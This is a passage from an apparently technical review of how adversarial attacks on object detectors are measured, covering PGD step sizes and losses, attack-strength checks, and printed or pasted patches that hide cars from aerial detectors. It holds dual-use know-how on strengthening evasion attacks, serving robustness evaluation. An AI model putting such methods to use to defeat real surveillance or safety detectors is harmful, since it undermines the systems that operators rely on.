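The conclusion from Li and colleagues' results depends heavily on whether the drop in AP is expressed as points lost or as retention. The scores below are for their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone, tested on COCO's ground-level photographs under 20 steps of PGD on the class loss at a budget of 4/255. The points lost and the retention are calculated from their AP figures.

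| Size of object | Clean AP | AP under attack | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 37% |
| Medium | 32.4 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 46% |
| Large | 40.7 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 55% |

Large objects lose about twice as many points as small ones, but small objects keep only 37% of their clean score, compared with 55% for large ones. Which size suffers more therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the clean score. The other two detectors show the same pattern. FCOS lost 10.0 points on small objects and 18.4 on large ones, keeping 39% and 55% of its clean scores. DN-DETR lost 7.2 and 22.9 points, keeping 42% and 54%.

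As with whole detectors, a low clean AP limits how many points a size bin can lose. Retention avoids that limit, but it can make a trivial loss look dramatic when the clean score is very low. For example, an AP-S that falls from 2 to 1 has halved, but the detector was already almost useless on small objects.

Li and colleagues' third conclusion is that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size, which they infer from accuracy following a similar trend across sizes before and after the attack. Their example is DN-DETR, which scores 49.6 on large objects before the attack, while the other two detectors score about 41. Under attack it still leads on large objects, with 26.7 against about 22. On small objects it has the lowest score of the three both before and after the attack.

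The claim by Li and colleagues holds for the ranking of the scores, but the attack does not remove the same share of AP at every size, since retention rises from 37% for small objects to 55% for large ones. A fairer test compares bins with nearly the same clean AP. Faster R-CNN with an ordinary backbone scores 31.9 on large clean objects and 15.5 under attack, while the version with the robust backbone scores 32.4 on medium clean objects and 14.9 under attack. The two bins end up almost level, which supports the claim. The ordinary backbone usually does worse under attack, though, so the large objects may still have had some advantage from their size. The test does not work for small objects because, among the adversarially trained detectors, every small bin has a lower clean AP than every medium bin.

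The breakdown is even less informative for detectors with no defence. Faster R-CNN with normal training fell from 24.3 to 0.0 on small objects and from 52.6 to 0.1 on large ones. Retention is practically zero at every size, so only a weaker attack could show which objects fail first.

When a detector keeps some accuracy under attack, a size breakdown can show which objects a defence helps. Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, which had proved more robust as an image classifier, and AP under the class attack rose from 14.8 to 19.0. Retention rose from 55% to 61% for large objects but only from 37% to 38% for small ones. They suggest that the parts of a detector meant to help with small objects, such as features computed at several scales, stop working properly under attack, and they recommend adversarial training aimed at small objects.

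### The survey's finding on small objects

In their 2024 survey, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that small objects are significantly more vulnerable than medium or large ones. They computed adversarial perturbations with a budget of 10/255 against ensembles of surrogate detectors and tested the images on many other detectors, all trained on COCO in the usual way. The table shows some of the drops in AP for images computed against a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv3.

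| Detector tested | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | 27.2% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B backbone | 11.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 20.8% | 17.7% | 22.4% |

DETR is a transformer-based detector, and Grounding DINO is a newer one trained on text as well as images. Grounding DINO's score barely drops on large objects, but the relative drop is eight times as large on small objects.

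These drops are 100% minus the retention, so the finding agrees with the retention column for Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN and does not imply that small objects lose more points. Nguyen and colleagues' Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 37% of its clean score on small objects and 28% on large ones. If its clean scores had matched those of Li and colleagues' normally trained version, 24.3 and 52.6, it would have lost about 9 points on small objects and 15 on large ones. Nguyen and colleagues take the larger relative drop as a weakness specific to small objects, while Li and colleagues attribute it to low clean accuracy. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

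YOLOv3 is the exception in the table. With the Darknet-53 backbone, it lost more on large objects than on small ones in two of the three sets of attacked images. That detector was one of the stand-ins in all three sets, so its test was close to a white-box attack. A YOLOv3 with a lighter backbone, which was not a stand-in, lost slightly less on small objects than on the other sizes in one set.

The survey's overall drops are not comparable with its drops by size, because Nguyen and colleagues computed the overall drop at an IoU of 0.5 and the drops by size over the ten stricter thresholds. For FCOS, under the attack computed against four stand-ins, the overall drop is 26.8%, which is smaller than the drops for small (30.6%), medium (27.9%) and large objects (30.1%). The survey also includes a baseline of random noise with the same budget, which lowered the overall scores by 2% to 6%. That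 baseline is not broken down by size, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage to small objects any noise of that strength would have caused.

### An earlier result with background changes

Nguyen and colleagues write that they know of no research specifically on adversarial attacks on small objects, but some earlier papers do report attack results by size. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, changed pixels only in small background areas near the objects, so faintly that people would hardly notice. They tested five versions of Faster R-CNN on 2,000 COCO photographs and sorted the objects into four groups by size, without using COCO's limits. These are the AP50 scores for the smallest and largest groups with two of the backbones:

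| Backbone | Group | Clean | Under attack | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | smallest | 20.1 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | largest | 70.4 | 64.3 | 6.1 | 91% |
| ResNet-152 | smallest | 20.0 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 23% |
| ResNet-152 | largest | 72.0 | 43.2 | 28.8 | 60% |

With ResNet-50, the smallest objects lose more points than the largest and keep a smaller share of their score. With ResNet-152, the largest objects lose almost twice as many points as the smallest but still keep a much larger share. The smallest objects keep a smaller share than the largest with all five backbones, but they lose more points with only three.

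Li, Bian and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed size of the network's filters, which take in more of the surroundings when the object is small. An attack that alters only the surroundings can therefore affect small objects more. The method may add to the effect, because each background area starts at a fifth of the object's size but then grows in steps of 2% of the image's shorter side. If that side is 480 pixels, one step adds about 10 pixels, which is more than half the width of a 16-pixel object but only a twentieth of the width of a 200-pixel one.

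With ResNet-50, overall mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 64.7 to 39.8, a retention of 62%. This overall figure doesn't show how much retention varied with object size, from 91% for the largest objects to 13% for the smallest.

### Success rates by size

Attack success rates can also be split by object size, and they can give the opposite result. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) digitally pastes patches onto people in ground-level photographs. It defines ASRs, ASRm and ASRl, modelled on AP-S, AP-M and AP-L, as the attack success rates on small, medium and large people. An attack succeeds if the detector returns no box that matches the person's labelled box at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

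| Images shown to YOLOv3 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 20.7% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Patch of random noise | 25.0% | 16.6% | 23.6% |
| Earlier patch attack | 83.0% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Lei and colleagues' patch | 87.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% |

Small people were the hardest to hide. The earlier patch also succeeded less often on them than on large people with two other detectors, at 73% against 90% for RetinaNet and 53% against 71% for YOLOv4. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the patch shrinking along with the person. Their patches start at 950 by 950 pixels, and shrinking removes the fine detail that much of the effect depends on. They designed their own patch to rely more on coarse patterns, which raised the success rate on small people by about 4 percentage points. JPEG compression also removes fine detail, and it lowered the earlier patch's success rate by 11.8 percentage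 points on small people and 4.0 on large ones.

This success rate is measured against every labelled person, including those the detector misses on clean images, so it is 21% for small people even in the rows without an attack. Chow and colleagues' version avoids this by starting from the boxes detected on the clean image. If the people missed on clean images stay missed, the earlier patch hid about 79% of the small people that YOLOv3 had found and 96% of the large ones, so small people are still harder to hide after this correction.

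The size bins in this test differ considerably from COCO's. Lei and colleagues classify a person as small if the box is less than 30% of the image's height and large if it is more than 60%, because these limits make the groups roughly equal in number. Their detectors received 612 by 612 pixel images, so a "small" person could be 183 pixels tall, which would often be large under COCO's definition. On a 1,024-pixel aerial tile, anything less than 307 pixels high would be small under the same rule, including nearly every vehicle.

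These results are consistent with the lower retention of small objects under faint changes. A pixel budget lets the attacker change every pixel of a small object and its surroundings by up to the same amount, whereas a patch that shrinks with the object leaves fewer pixels to alter. Whether small objects are more vulnerable therefore depends partly on which disturbance the tester chose. The shrinking problem is extreme for a patch on a car roof in an aerial image, where the whole car may measure only 20 pixels.

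### Aerial images and the class average

Studies of attacks on aerial detectors seem to rarely report AP by object size, although a firm count would need a systematic search. The main measures in *ARMOR*, *ColorFD* and the work on transferring printed patches to aerial vehicle detection do not separate objects by size. The per-size findings for COCO are the best available guide, but they come from photographs whose viewpoints, crowding and image scales differ from those of aerial images.

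Without a size breakdown, readers of aerial papers mostly have to rely on mAP, which falls only slightly when a detector stops detecting a whole class. DOTA-v1.0 has 15 classes, so a fall in small-vehicle AP from 60 to 0 would lower mAP by only 4 points, and a detector with a clean mAP of 76 would keep 95% of its score. An attack that lowered AP by 4 points in every class would produce the same mAP.

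AP for each class would reveal the failure, and for small vehicles it comes close to a score for small objects. For other classes, it is a worse measure of how well a detector finds small objects. Ships range from boats a few pixels long to tankers hundreds of pixels long, so a detector could miss every boat and still have a respectable AP for ships.

AP-S deals with that problem, but it is again a mean over classes. COCO's program leaves out any class that has no objects in the bin and weights the others equally. If a test set had 10,000 small vehicles and five small storage tanks, the two classes would count equally, and missing one tank could lower AP-S as much as missing 2,000 vehicles. Readers of an aerial detector's AP-S therefore also need the number of objects in each class and bin.

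## Attack strength: budget, step count, step size and loss

AP under attack depends on the attack as much as on the detector. PGD searches for a harmful change to the image but is not guaranteed to find the worst one, so the detector might score lower against a better attack with the same budget. A weak search makes a fragile detector look robust, and readers can't tell this from the score alone, so they have to judge the attack's settings.

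### What PGD does at each step

Let δₜ be the change to the image after t steps. PGD computes the next change as

δₜ₊₁ = clip_ε( δₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether the loss L would rise or fall if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero). PGD moves each pixel value by the step size α in that direction, and the clip function cuts any change larger than the budget ε back to ε. PGD also keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. It then computes a new gradient on the altered image and repeats the procedure.

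The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step and is far weaker than an attack that takes many. In *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, Dai (2024) attacked a YOLOv4 detector trained on NWPU VHR-10, a ten-class remote sensing dataset. FGSM lowered the detector's mAP from 89.5 on clean images to 68.0, while a ten-step iterative attack lowered it to 3.1. Dai took the FGSM settings from earlier work on ground-level images, so the two attacks may differ in more than the number of steps.

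The step count and step size together determine how much of the budget the attack can use. A pixel value that starts unchanged needs ε/α steps in one direction to reach the limit. Each step in the other direction adds two to the total, the step itself and another to undo it. With 20 steps of ε/4, a pixel value can move the wrong way eight times and still reach the limit, compared with only twice for 25 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 20/255.

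An attacker can start PGD from the clean image or first add random noise within the budget. Random noise lets the attacker run PGD several times from different starting points and keep the most harmful result for each image, in case one run gets stuck in a poor spot. A single noisy start can weaken the attack. Dai compared the two starting points under three weightings of the loss, and the noisy start left mAP 1.0 to 2.2 points higher each time. With ten steps of 1 and a budget of 6, the attack probably used some of its steps to undo unhelpful noise.

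Most of the work described so far limits the change to each pixel value, but *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads an L2 budget of 1 evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each value can change by only 0.14 brightness levels out of 255. Concentrated on a single vehicle of 20 by 20 pixels, the same budget allows 7.4 levels, close to the common per-pixel budget of 8. Divided among 100 such vehicles, it allows 0.74 levels on each. An L2 budget therefore allows less change per object in more crowded scenes, unlike a per-pixel budget.

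### Why the step size matters

If a PGD attack starts from the clean image with a budget of 8 and a step size of 8, the first step changes a pixel value by 8 in one direction. The second step either pushes it further, which clipping cancels, or brings it back to 0. However many steps follow, the change can only be −8, 0 or 8. With a step size of 2, it can take nine values, from −8 to 8 in steps of 2. Smaller steps also make better use of the gradient, because the gradient is reliable only near the image on which PGD computed it, and a step of 8 moves almost every pixel value by the whole budget.

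The result of testing one published claim depended on the step size. Li and colleagues found that earlier papers on defending detectors had tested only with FGSM and with PGD at a step size equal to the budget, ε. They compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and ε/4 did the most damage. They then attacked the earlier defences on the 4,952 ground-level test images of PASCAL VOC, using 20 steps of ε/4 and a budget of 8/255.

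One of these defences, AARD, includes a component that tries to tell attacked images from clean ones. Its developers reported an AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on the class loss. Li and colleagues used the released code and trained weights, kept the budget, and changed only the step size. AP50 fell to 0.7, slightly below the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. They found that the component worked only when the changes were large, so several small steps could get past it.

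The table shows their AP50 scores for SSD. Plain adversarial training here uses attacks on the ordinary detection loss.

| Defence | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

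MTD, Zhang and Wang's method, trains on images that raise either the class loss or the box loss, whichever is larger. CWAT weights the loss so that classes with many objects do not dominate. Neither did better than plain adversarial training, and their scores under attack were within 1.1 points of its scores on both SSD and Faster R-CNN.

AARD's clean scores were a reason to doubt its robustness. The three methods that kept some accuracy under attack all lost more than 20 points on clean images, while AARD lost less than one. A defence can in principle be robust without losing much clean accuracy, but a claim of strong robustness with almost no loss needs to be tested with an especially thorough attack.

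Li and colleagues found the same problem in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. An earlier study's attack had lowered an undefended network's quality score to 12.3, and Li and colleagues' attack lowered it to 1.5. The earlier study's defended network scored 15.9 under the weaker attack, only 3.6 points more than the undefended network, so much of its apparent robustness may have come from the weakness of the attack. Li and colleagues could not check this directly because they did not have the defended network's weights.

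### Which part of the loss the attacker raises

The choice of loss can matter as much as the step size. The table shows AP50 for three adversarially trained detectors that Li and colleagues tested on COCO with a budget of 4/255.

| Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
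| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

For Faster R-CNN, switching between the class loss and the box loss changes the score by 15 points. Li and colleagues' main proposed improvement is to start from a robust backbone, which raised the same detector's AP50 under the class attack by 6.9 points. A paper that tested only the box attack could therefore report a larger gain from its choice of attack than from a real improvement.

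The box attack does less damage here partly because a misplaced box can still count as correct under AP50. Attacking the class and box losses together was weaker than attacking the class loss alone against Faster R-CNN, and slightly stronger against the other two detectors. A pixel value can move in only one direction at a time, so when the two losses favour opposite directions, the attack can follow only one of them.

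The box attack can be stronger than the class attack on other images. Lébé and colleagues tested detectors on LARD, whose runway images come from flight simulators and usually contain one very small object. An ordinary FCOS had an mAP at IoU 0.5 of 16.0 under the class attack and only 2.2 under the box attack. For SSD the two attacks were almost equally strong, with mAPs of 2.6 and 1.6. Small shifts in a box matter more for small objects, which may explain the FCOS result. LARD is closer to aerial imagery than COCO is, so testers of aerial detectors should not assume that the class attack is the stronger one.

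Testing with a single attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is. On LARD, their more robust version of FCOS scored 88.8 on clean images, 87.7 under an attack that fabricates objects and 82.4 under one that makes objects vanish, but only 37.4 under the box attack. The clean score comes from the full test set and the attacked scores from 1,000 randomly chosen images, but that difference cannot account for the drop to 37.4.

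Attackers can also weight the parts of the loss differently. Dai tried 64 weightings of the class, box and confidence losses, then added a fourth part that stretches predicted boxes out of shape. With the best weights, the new part lowered YOLOv4's mAP from 3.1 to 0.8. Giving it too much weight made the attack weaker than leaving it out, and the best weights differed between models.

That gain was uneven across classes. For vehicles, the fourth part raised AP from 0.28 to 2.19 in the attack without starting noise, and from 0.33 to 8.79 in the attack with noise. AP for storage tanks was also higher under the supposedly stronger attack. Dai attributes this to the objects standing close together, which lets a stretched box overlap a neighbour's labelled box and count as correct. The attack that lowers mAP most may therefore not be the worst case for crowded small objects, and testers who care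 about them should choose the loss based on AP for those classes.

The loss also has to cover the boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) would delete. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvYOLO* that an attack computed only on the final boxes gets no gradient from the suppressed ones, so they compute the box loss between every candidate box and every labelled object. Liao and colleagues ran into a related problem when their target detector found the same object again from a neighbouring point.

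They point out another gap, which matters particularly for aerial images. If an image contains no labelled objects, the loss can be zero, and the attack then leaves the image unchanged. They address this by adding random fake objects to the labels. A large satellite picture can yield many empty tiles, and an attack that skips them cannot reveal the false alarms an attacker could cause there.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

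The simplest check is to add steps until AP stops falling. Dai ran each attack on YOLOv4 with 1 to 15 steps, and mAP levelled off after about ten. Because the step size was 1 and the budget 6, an attack with fewer than six steps could not use the whole budget, so the early drop in mAP reflects larger changes to the image as well as a better search. The check is more convincing when the step count goes well beyond the number needed to use the whole budget.

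PGD can still increase the damage after the perturbation reaches the budget, by reversing the change to some pixels and leaving others alone. Reaching the budget therefore does not show that the search has finished. With a step size equal to the budget, PGD reaches it in the first step, as happened in the attack that made AARD look more robust than it was.

A tester should also try several step sizes, as Li and colleagues did, because the best one depends on the detector and the number of steps. Another option is to shrink the step size during the attack. Against a YOLOv5m trained on DIOR, Dai measured an mAP of 6.9 under PGD and 4.3 under a variant with shrinking steps, using the same loss weights for both.

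Restarts are rarer. Li and colleagues, Lébé and colleagues, and Dai describe none. When attacking a detector with restarts, the tester has to decide which run did the most harm to an image, a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers. The tester can keep the run with the highest loss, but that run does not always lower AP the most.

In Kang and Baek's tests of EMS-YOLO, for example, a ten-step PGD attack left AP50 at 0.042, lower than the 0.056 under APGD, which adapts its step size, or the 0.063 under a different loss based on the margin between class scores. Their main attack lowers the detector's confidences, which alone need not lower AP, as the earlier example of halved confidences showed. The gap between 0.042 and 0.056 may also be noise, since clean AP varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Either way, the safest figure to report is the lowest AP from any of the attacks.

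Testers should also repeat the attack at several budgets. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so AP should never rise as the budget grows. AP should reach zero by a per-pixel budget of 128 on the scale of 0 to 255, because the attacker can then turn every image the same uniform grey, in which no detector can find objects. If AP levels off above zero there, the attack is failing.

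A curve over several budgets can also reveal differences that don't show up at a single budget. Lébé and colleagues built two versions of SSD that limit how far a small change to the image can alter the class scores, one stricter than the other. Under a vanishing attack on the ground-level driving images of KITTI, the looser version scored 76.3 and the stricter one 75.9 at an L2 budget of 1. At a budget of 3, the looser version scored 43.2 and the stricter one 64.9.

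The attack must also account for the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and computes the gradient through both the detector and the defence. Li and colleagues regard their attacks as adaptive because they use the full gradient of the detector's final loss. If a tester computes the attack on the bare detector and then adds an image-cleaning filter, the result is closer to a transfer attack. Such a test can show only that the defence works against an attacker who does not know about it.

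Some defences make gradients useless to the attacker without making the detector robust, a problem called obfuscated gradients. One warning sign is a weaker attack that does more damage than a stronger one. Kang and Baek noticed this pattern in their own results but argue that the gradients were still informative, partly because attacks transferred between models had little effect and partly because more steps removed more boxes.

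Comparing white-box and transfer attacks helps test whether the white-box attack is strong enough. The white-box attack should do more damage because the attacker has more information, so if a transfer attack does more, the white-box attack is too weak. Li and colleagues' results pass this test. Their adversarially trained DN-DETR had an AP50 of 27.7 against the attack computed on itself, and between 33.9 and 35.9 against attacks computed on five other detectors.

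### Why AutoAttack does not carry over

Researchers can test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard suite that leaves little to set beyond the budget. Its four attacks are two forms of APGD, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one that uses random trials instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

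Li and colleagues chose their smaller step size on the AutoAttack paper's advice. They did not use AutoAttack itself, because they say it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the image's one label. A detector returns many boxes, so there is no single test of success, and an attack may hide three vehicles out of 400, misplace ten and add a false one.

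When several attacks are run on a classifier, the tester can combine the worst result for each image into one accuracy. With a detector, it is hard to find the combination of per-image results that gives the lowest AP, because AP ranks the boxes from all the images together. AutoAttack also saves time by dropping each image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, which a tester cannot do when success on an image is not clearly defined.

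Parts of the suite can still be useful. Kang and Baek's use of APGD shows that its adaptive step size works with a detection loss. A tester can build a comparable suite from APGD, several losses and restarts, but running it on aerial images takes a long time. Dai and colleagues' attack takes 0.64 seconds per 640 by 640 pixel image on one graphics card. At that speed, attacking the roughly 1,200 tiles of a large satellite image once would take about 13 minutes, and using three losses with five restarts each would take more than three hours.

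### How the aerial studies measure up

*Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, a 2023 workshop paper by Chen and Chu, proposes combining optical, infrared and radar sensors and weighting each according to the weather. Despite the title, they did not attack any images. They ran ten missions in a wargame simulator and drew each sensor's chance of success under attack at random, from a range of about 40% to 60% before adjusting for weather. The combined system found the target nine times, compared with five to eight times for single sensors. This result depends on the assumed ranges, so it does not show how a detector responds to a given attack budget.

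Dai's attacks on images were strong enough for the undefended detectors they targeted. The best attack on each detector lowered mAP to between 0.8 and 6.6, so a stronger one could lower it by only a few more points. Dai also varied the number of steps, the starting point and the loss weights, but only at a budget of 6. The same settings might be too weak for a defended detector, where the same score can result from real robustness or from an attack that failed to find an effective perturbation.

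Dai and colleagues used a much larger budget, 20/255, with 25 steps of 1/255. They measure attack success as the percentage of mAP lost. In white-box tests on undefended YOLO detectors, a basic iterative attack came close to 99%, so the small steps did not prevent a strong attack. When they transferred the attack to other YOLO versions, its success fell below 25%. Their method, which computes the attack on a network designed to resemble several YOLO versions at once, reached an average of 67.5% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.7% on the ship dataset HRSC2016. A tester who had tried only the basic transfer attack would have greatly overestimated the detectors' robustness. They also tested the number of steps and the initial step size.

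Lébé and colleagues, whose images are not specifically aerial, come closest to a full set of checks for a defended detector. They used six attacks with 40 to 100 steps and plotted AP over a range of budgets. But they do not give the step size, and they chose the number of steps so that each attack would reach its budget, which does not guarantee that the search finished. On KITTI, their stricter SSD scored 48.9 under the box attack at a budget of 3, so its curve was still far from zero.

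Their comparison of two adversarially trained detectors also looks different in the worst case. On PASCAL VOC at a budget of 5, adding their constraint to SSD raised its score by up to 15 points on attacks not used in training. But its lowest score over the six attacks was 13.2, compared with 15.1 for the ordinary SSD with the same training. Which detector is more robust depends on whether the attacker can choose the attack.

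These checks matter most for an aerial study that proposes a defence. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains in mAP under PGD on PASCAL VOC and DIOR, with high accuracy on clean images, but its abstract gives no budget, step count or step size. The training combines an attack on several parts of the loss with a balance between classes, much as MTD and CWAT do separately. Neither MTD nor CWAT beat plain adversarial training once Li and colleagues used smaller steps, so the gains on DIOR would be most convincing if the new method beat plain adversarial training under that stronger attack.

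## Patch attacks: what the test set-up decides

A patch is limited by its size, its position and how much of its pattern reaches the detector, rather than by a perturbation budget. In most tests, the tester chooses all three. These choices matter a great deal for aerial detectors because most published attacks on them use patches. Mei and colleagues list 15 attacks on detectors for overhead images, and 12 of them use patches. For six of those 12, the developers tested only edited image files and never printed a patch.

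### Patch size and scaling

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches on real cars. Their roof patch measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres, or one square metre. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, so the patch hides about 12% of it. The same patch would hide about 3% of a lorry measuring 12 by 2.5 metres, and would take up less than 0.1% of an airliner's bounding box. A patch-attack score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the patch's area as a share of the object's area.

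Some testers keep the patch at one physical size, and others scale it to each object. Mei and colleagues describe a method that fits the patch to the width and height of each aircraft. A patch covering 12% of an airliner's bounding box would be about 13 metres square. A scaled patch can therefore produce strong results on large objects, but an attacker would struggle to reproduce those results.

The choice between a fixed and a scaled patch also affects results broken down by object size. A patch of fixed size covers a larger share of small objects, which should make them easier to hide. A scaled patch shrinks with the object. At 12% of the object's area, it has about 1,200 pixels on an object 100 pixels square and 48 on one 20 pixels square. This made small people the hardest to hide in the tests by Lei and colleagues.

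The patch's size in pixels also depends on the camera. Du and colleagues designed the roof patch at 200 by 160 pixels. The printed sheet would cover about 12 by 8 pixels in an image at 0.1 metres per pixel, about 4 by 3 at 0.3 metres, and barely more than one pixel at the 0.81 metres of some DOTA satellite images. Du and colleagues conclude that such patches threaten the analysis of satellite imagery, but they took their photographs from heights of 40 and 60 metres, so their results cannot show that a patch of this size would work from orbit. A digital test on satellite images has the same problem if the pasted patch has more detail than the satellite could record.

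### On the car or beside it, pasted or printed

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 car detector in two places, a side street filmed from the tenth floor of a building and a car park filmed from a drone. Besides the roof patch, they tried three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The strips leave the car uncovered, so any loss of confidence must come from the changed surroundings. Together, however, they have almost twice the area of the roof patch, so the comparison varies size as well as placement. Du and colleagues could not test the strips in the car park because the cars stood so close together that the strips would have covered neighbouring ones. Tests of patches beside objects may therefore leave out the crowded scenes that are typical of aerial images.

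Du and colleagues defined three metrics based on the objectness score. For pasted patches, they use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). The tester runs the detector on the same image with and without the patch, calculates the percentage drop in each car's objectness score, and averages the drops. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop is 67%.

This calculation needs a matching pair of images, and two real photographs never match exactly. For printed patches, Du and colleagues filmed each car with and without the patch. The objectness score ratio (OSR) is the car's average objectness in the frames with the patch divided by its average in the frames without it. An OSR of 0.25 means that the car's average objectness with the patch was a quarter of that without it.

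The table shows how much objectness parked cars lost in the side street in sunlight, calculated as 1 minus the OSR.

| Placement | Pasted | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Around the car | 81% | 57% | 25% |

Pasting gives the right result for the roof patch but overstates the effect of the strips, so it ranks the two placements in the wrong order. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* suggests that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground work only if they lie in the right place relative to it, which pasting guarantees but laying out paper strips does not. The paper adds new digital tests, but its physical results and frame counts are those of Du and colleagues, whom it cites. The two papers therefore provide only one physical experiment, on three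 cars.

Results also varied widely between cars and places. The white car with a printed roof patch in sunlight lost 72% of its objectness in the side street but only 25% in the car park, where the digital test had predicted an average loss of 88%. The blue car in the car park lost 79%, but it stood in the shade and had a lower score even without a patch. The tests covered too few cars to separate the effects of colour, light and location. Du and colleagues explain that flight approval, staffing and uncontrollable conditions kept them from testing every combination.

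The normalised detection rate (NDR) comes closer than the OSR to measuring whether the car still appears on an operator's screen. The NDR is the share of patched frames in which the car's objectness reaches a threshold, divided by the same share for bare frames. If the detector finds the car in 90% of bare frames and 45% of patched ones, the NDR is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the shares were 20% and 10%, although that detector already missed the car in most bare frames. Because the NDR depends on the threshold, Du and colleagues plotted it over a range of thresholds.

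### Why a test needs a random patch

A patch on a roof hides part of the car whatever is printed on it. To find out how much of the damage comes from the attacker's pattern, the tester also needs a control, an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place. Du and colleagues used random patterns. So did *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, with these results for pasted patches in the side street:

| Patch | mAP | Objectness lost (AORR) |
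|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0 | 29% |
| Optimised, on the roof | 6.0 | 73% |
| Random, around the car | 27.3 | 21% |
| Optimised, around the car | 7.5 | 86% |

The optimised roof patch lowers mAP by about 50 points, but a random patch lowers it by 36, or 72% of that loss. The random patch causes only 40% of the loss in objectness. The paper concludes that the optimised patterns, rather than the covering of the car, cause most of the damage. The objectness figures support this, but for the roof patch the mAP figures suggest the opposite. The two measures may differ because even a moderate loss of confidence can push a car below false boxes in the ranking, which lowers mAP.

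The paper's conclusion that adding simulated weather effects while computing the patch weakens the attack also depends on the measure. For all three placements tested, which included strips on only two sides of the car, it holds by AORR but not by mAP. The roof patch lowers mAP to 4.1 with weather effects and to 6.0 without them.

*ARMOR*, published in August 2026, compares defences using a random-patch control. Its own defence trains the detector on images with the background blacked out and random patches on the cars. One test measures average confidence on drone footage of a car park. The transfer patch was computed on the undefended detector, and the defence-aware patch on the detector under test.

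| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned on local images | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Here the patch's pattern causes most of the damage, since the control, a random patch, accounts for 0.12 of the undefended detector's total loss of 0.74. The fine-tuned detector is barely affected by a random patch but loses about half its confidence under the defence-aware one, so testing it only with random patches would have made it look robust.

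Random pixels are an imperfect control because they are grainy, whereas attackers make printed patches smooth so that the effect survives blurring and low resolution. SHIELD, one of the defences compared, relies on JPEG compression, which smooths out grain. It worked well against random patches but did little against the smooth attack patches. A smooth, unoptimised pattern would be a closer match. The control also favours ARMOR, whose training included random patches.

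The main comparison in *ARMOR* uses the side-street images of Du and colleagues, with 780 for training and 63 for testing. All of them come from one camera pointed at one street, so the test images are much less varied than images of 63 separate places would be. Under the defence-aware patch, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the best of the other defences. When the patch was computed in other ways, ARMOR's score ranged from 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.50, to 0.66. That range is more than half as wide as ARMOR's lead. The car-park test supports the ranking in a second location, where ARMOR led the fine-tuned detector by 0.28.

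The side-street results also show why average confidence is not enough by itself. The table compares two versions of the detector, both under patches computed to defeat them:

| Training | Average confidence | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weather effects | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Background blacked out, random patches, no final phase with ordinary images | 0.59 | 0.30 |

An operator using the fine-tuned version with a threshold of 0.50 would see almost none of the cars, but its AP is nearly perfect because the cars still rank above the false boxes. The other version keeps the cars' average confidence above the threshold, but it raises many false alarms because it has learned to mark anything that is not black. If we compared only confidence, the other version would look much better.

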